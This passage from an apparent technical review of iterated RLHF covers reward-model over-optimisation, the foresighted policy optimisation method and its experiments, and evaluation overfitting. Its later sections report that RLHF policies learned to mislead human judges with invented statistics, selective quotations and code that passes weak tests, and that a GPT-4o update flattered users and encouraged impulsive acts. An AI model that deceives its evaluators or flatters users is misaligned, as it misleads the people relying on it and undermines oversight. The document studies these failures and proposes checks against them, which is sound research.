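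Training on an underrated response can raise the scores of similar responses, including bad ones. The correction formula would count that as a benefit because it doesn't measure quality itself. The justification for using it therefore comes largely from experiments.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

*Foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO) adds the steering term, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$, to the policy's objective. Gauthier and colleagues propose two approximations that avoid inverting $H$.

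The *relaxed* version replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a response $y$ and a reference response $y'$, the correction is

$$-\delta\;\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\cdot\big[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)-\nabla_\phi r(x,y')\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ beats $y'$, minus the true probability. A positive $\delta$ means that the reward model is overconfident in $y$.

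In the invented question-answering task, the faulty reward model $r = 0.5c + 1.0L$ gives the long wrong answer a 92% chance of beating the short correct one, when the true chance is 10%, so $\delta$ is about 0.82. The gradients are the features, so the dot product is $(0,4)\cdot(-1,3)=12$ and the correction is −9.9. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the wrong answer's reward falls from 4.0 to −0.9. The short correct answer is the reference, so it gets no correction and its reward stays at 1.5. The policy would now favour the correct answer without any retraining of the reward model.

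The relaxed version needs the judge to evaluate every candidate response. The *lookahead* version avoids this by estimating $\delta$ from the reward model's last update. If the update reduced a response's lead over the reference, lookahead treats the response as still overrated. It can therefore compensate for an error before retraining has fully corrected it, but if the update lowered the score too far, lookahead will adjust it in the wrong direction.

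### Tests on a small network

In one simulation, responses were points in a ten-dimensional space with a single peak in quality. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps, and the reward model trained on the 50 latest rated responses, five of them new. The ordinary policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With relaxed FPO, which had access to the true quality, the policy ended close to the peak. Gauthier and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds to check that the result was stable.

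They also found two ways to prevent most of the collapse without FPO. One was to widen both hidden layers to 256 units. The other was to keep every rated response, which let the ordinary policy approach the peak even with the small network. Keeping only the latest 500 responses did not reliably help. At five new responses per pass, these cover only the last 100 passes, when the policy may have written much the same thing throughout. The full history also contains responses from before the policy drifted.

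FPO's derivation assumes a strongly convex loss. The researchers checked the curvature at 81 points during training and found that this assumption failed at every one. They also compared the correction with and without $H$, and the two changed the policy in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports leaving $H$ out, but it doesn't show that either version is right, since both come from the same derivation.

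### The test on a language model

The researchers also trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens to each of 500 prompts. Ordinary training reinforced the response with the highest score, while FPO reinforced the one with the highest corrected score. A separate 9-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared the trained policies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

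| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Relaxed FPO had an advantage over ordinary training because the simulated judge rated all eight candidates for every prompt, rather than only the chosen response and the reference. A fairer comparison would have used the same number of judgements to train the reward model, or let the judge pick the best candidate directly.

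The judge was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, and it rated a response by the probability it assigned to the text. Relaxed FPO therefore pulled the policy back towards text to which the starting model gave high probability, much as a KL penalty does. Ordinary training had no explicit penalty of this kind, so the gain may have come from staying close to the starting model rather than from foresight.

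The relaxed policy also seems to have become more cautious. On five of the paper's ten sample questions, it declined to answer or replied that it had no information, including when asked to name a federal state in the Gulf that begins with "United". The Qwen model had instructions to punish confident falsehoods, so declining may have helped. The reported win rates don't distinguish answering more accurately from answering less often.

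The lookahead result is a better test of the method, because lookahead chose responses without consulting the judge. It agreed with the judge 93% of the time about whether the reward model was overconfident, and it changed the choice of response for 45% of prompts. But its lead over ordinary training is weak evidence, because the reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. The three comparisons also don't agree well. If lookahead were as good as its 54.6% win rate suggests, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that relaxed FPO would beat it in about 59% of decided comparisons, rather than the observed 66%.

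This experiment trained only the reward model's last linear layer and froze the rest of the network. That makes the loss convex, so the theory fits this test better than it would a fully trained reward model. Freezing the network also limits what the reward model can learn, and the small network collapsed under that same condition. FPO might help less when the whole reward model can change. The test used one random seed, and the comparisons don't include the starting policy, so they can't show whether ordinary training collapsed or just improved less.

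### Why other loops improve with more rounds

Wolf and colleagues asked whether iteration solves over-optimisation, only postpones it, or makes it recur in different forms. Over-optimisation mostly shrank with pooled data and restarts, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' standard loop got worse.

The most likely explanation is how much data each loop kept. Gauthier and colleagues' standard loop kept only the latest 50 responses. Much of the collapse disappeared when they kept the full history, and the studies agree on this point.

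Restarting the policy probably matters too. In the small-network experiment, the policy continued from where it had drifted and its responses became less varied, so later data contained little contrast. A language model that returns to its starting point produces varied text again. The policies that Wolf and colleagues didn't restart also failed to recover, but the loss of variety could explain that even if the reward model hadn't reinforced its own errors.

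The loops also updated their reward models at different rates. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on at least 1,000 comparisons in each round, while Gauthier and colleagues made thousands of small adjustments to theirs. The reward model's capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Wolf and colleagues' model had only a hundredth as many parameters as the gold model and still improved.

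Alignment collapse is therefore a plausible risk for loops that use a small reward model, keep little past data and never restart the policy. Neither study tested FPO together with pooled data and restarts, so it isn't known whether FPO would help a project that already uses both. Pooling and restarting are simpler, so it makes sense to try them first.

### When the judges are wrong

None of these methods helps if the judgements are wrong. Each round brings the reward model closer to the judges, including their mistakes.

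Suppose a score is the sum of true quality, a bias that the judges share, and the reward model's own error, all independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Responses that score 3 standard deviations above the mean are on average 1.5 points better than usual and have 0.30 points more bias. If repeated rounds eliminate the reward model's own error, responses that score 3 standard deviations above the mean are 1.9 points better and have 0.39 points more bias. They are better responses, but they also contain more of what the judges wrongly like. Further rounds can't correct this, because the reward model already scores responses as the judges do.

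The judges' mistakes can also increase as the policy learns. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models and human judges. On one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the other task, the policy wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers knew the correct verdicts and paid the judges more for getting them right.

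| Task and reward | Increase in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on public votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, judges were wrong about 42.9% of the policy's answers before training and 58.5% after, the latter worse than random guessing.

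The trained policy supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. In one example, invented figures convinced a judge. The policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. Carelessness by the judges doesn't explain the results, because they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

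Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the problem. In the programming experiment, however, the researchers built the reward themselves from the two easiest tests to imitate how their judges worked. The judges were also under time pressure, so people with more time might be harder to mislead.

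The study covers only one round, but we can estimate how these verdicts would affect the next reward model. Suppose that judges approve a correct answer 70% of the time, and that when they approve both answers in a pair or neither, they choose at random. If they approve 41% of wrong answers, they choose the correct answer in 64.5% of pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, which gives it a lead of 0.60 points in the retrained reward model. If they approve 65% of wrong answers, they choose the correct one only 52.5% of the time, and its lead falls by five-sixths, to 0.10. If judges approved wrong answers more often than correct ones, the retrained model would penalise correctness.

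FPO can't detect this, because it treats the judges' preferences as the truth. Wang and colleagues note that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

Developers can check whether judges are being misled by having some responses judged twice, once under the usual conditions and once by people with enough time and resources to check every claim. In the question-answering dataset that Wen and colleagues used, groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. If approval rises from round to round under the usual conditions but not after careful checking, the policy is learning to persuade the judges.

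Reading a few responses is a weaker check, since developers can be misled too. Wen and colleagues also adapted an automated method that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their policies.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began rolling back the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

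With the update, OpenAI had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an "additional reward signal", Emma Roth of The Verge reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. The company said that its efforts to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data might together have contributed to the flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear from these accounts how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

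A new signal can make a reward worse even if the original reward model doesn't change. Suppose the original reward model scores an honest answer 0.8 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 0.6 points ahead. If developers add the ratings with a weight of 2, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 points. With $\beta = 0.25$, the original reward multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 25, but the combined reward divides them by about 5.

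Ratings of single responses also miss slow effects. A user may enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant and regret it a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's explanation that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Signals from users may also have contributed to the failure of Meta's version 12.

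Restarting the policy would not have prevented this. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, quotes the company as saying that it trains updates by taking a pre-trained base model and first fine-tuning it on examples of ideal responses. If every update begins this way, none inherits an earlier policy's bad habits, but a fresh policy will learn new ones if the reward favours them.

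Roth reports that before the release, some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off", and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. An impression like that is hard to weigh against numerical results, but it can be a reason to look for a specific fault before releasing a model.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* new training techniques and system prompts (standing instructions) to steer the model away from sycophancy, more safeguards for honesty, and wider testing by users.

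A developer can also test a revised reward before training any policy on it. For sycophancy, the test could use pairs of responses to a user's false statement, where one response agrees and the other politely corrects the mistake. If the old reward ranks the correction higher in 80% of pairs and the new one does so in only 55%, the revision has weakened the protection against sycophancy. Developers would need similar tests for other faults they have already fixed, because a new signal can bring any of them back.

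### Using the same test in every round

If developers reuse the same evaluation set over several rounds, the luck involved in picking the best version can build up, even with accurate judges and a sound reward. They may never train on the set, but they use it to choose data mixtures, penalties and snapshots.

Suppose a developer compares every new version with the same old policy on 1,000 fixed prompts, and all versions are equally good. In each round, the developer tries ten variants of the current version and keeps the one with the highest win rate. Each variant differs enough that the result on 200 random prompts is a new coin toss. The other 800 results stay the same, so much of the luck from earlier rounds carries over.

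| Round | Average win rate of the chosen version, reused prompts | Expected win rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 50% |
| 4 | 54.3% | 50% |
| 6 | 55.4% | 50% |

After six rounds, the apparent gain is well outside the usual 3-point margin of error, although nothing has improved. That margin assumes that the developer chose the version without looking at the test. More judgements of the same responses wouldn't help, because part of the luck comes from which prompts are in the set.

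Developers can also overfit an evaluation set by reading it. If they see a bad answer to a test prompt and write corrective pairs for similar prompts, the next version will probably do better on the test than on other examples of the same fault. Old test comparisons can also end up in the reward model's training data by accident when developers pool comparisons.

The remedy is to collect fresh judgements on new prompts for each final decision. The developer can keep one set of prompts for everyday choices and reserve another that nobody looks at until the round's candidate is chosen. If the result is disappointing and the developer tries other variants, the next candidate needs another new set.

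Reserving new comparisons for testing only delays their use in training by one round. Out of 5,000 new comparisons in a round, a developer could reserve 1,000 for the final test and add them to the reward model's training data in the next round. Developers can also use older test sets that have stayed out of training to check whether a new version has lost an ability that earlier ones had, but a rising score on those sets is weak evidence of progress.
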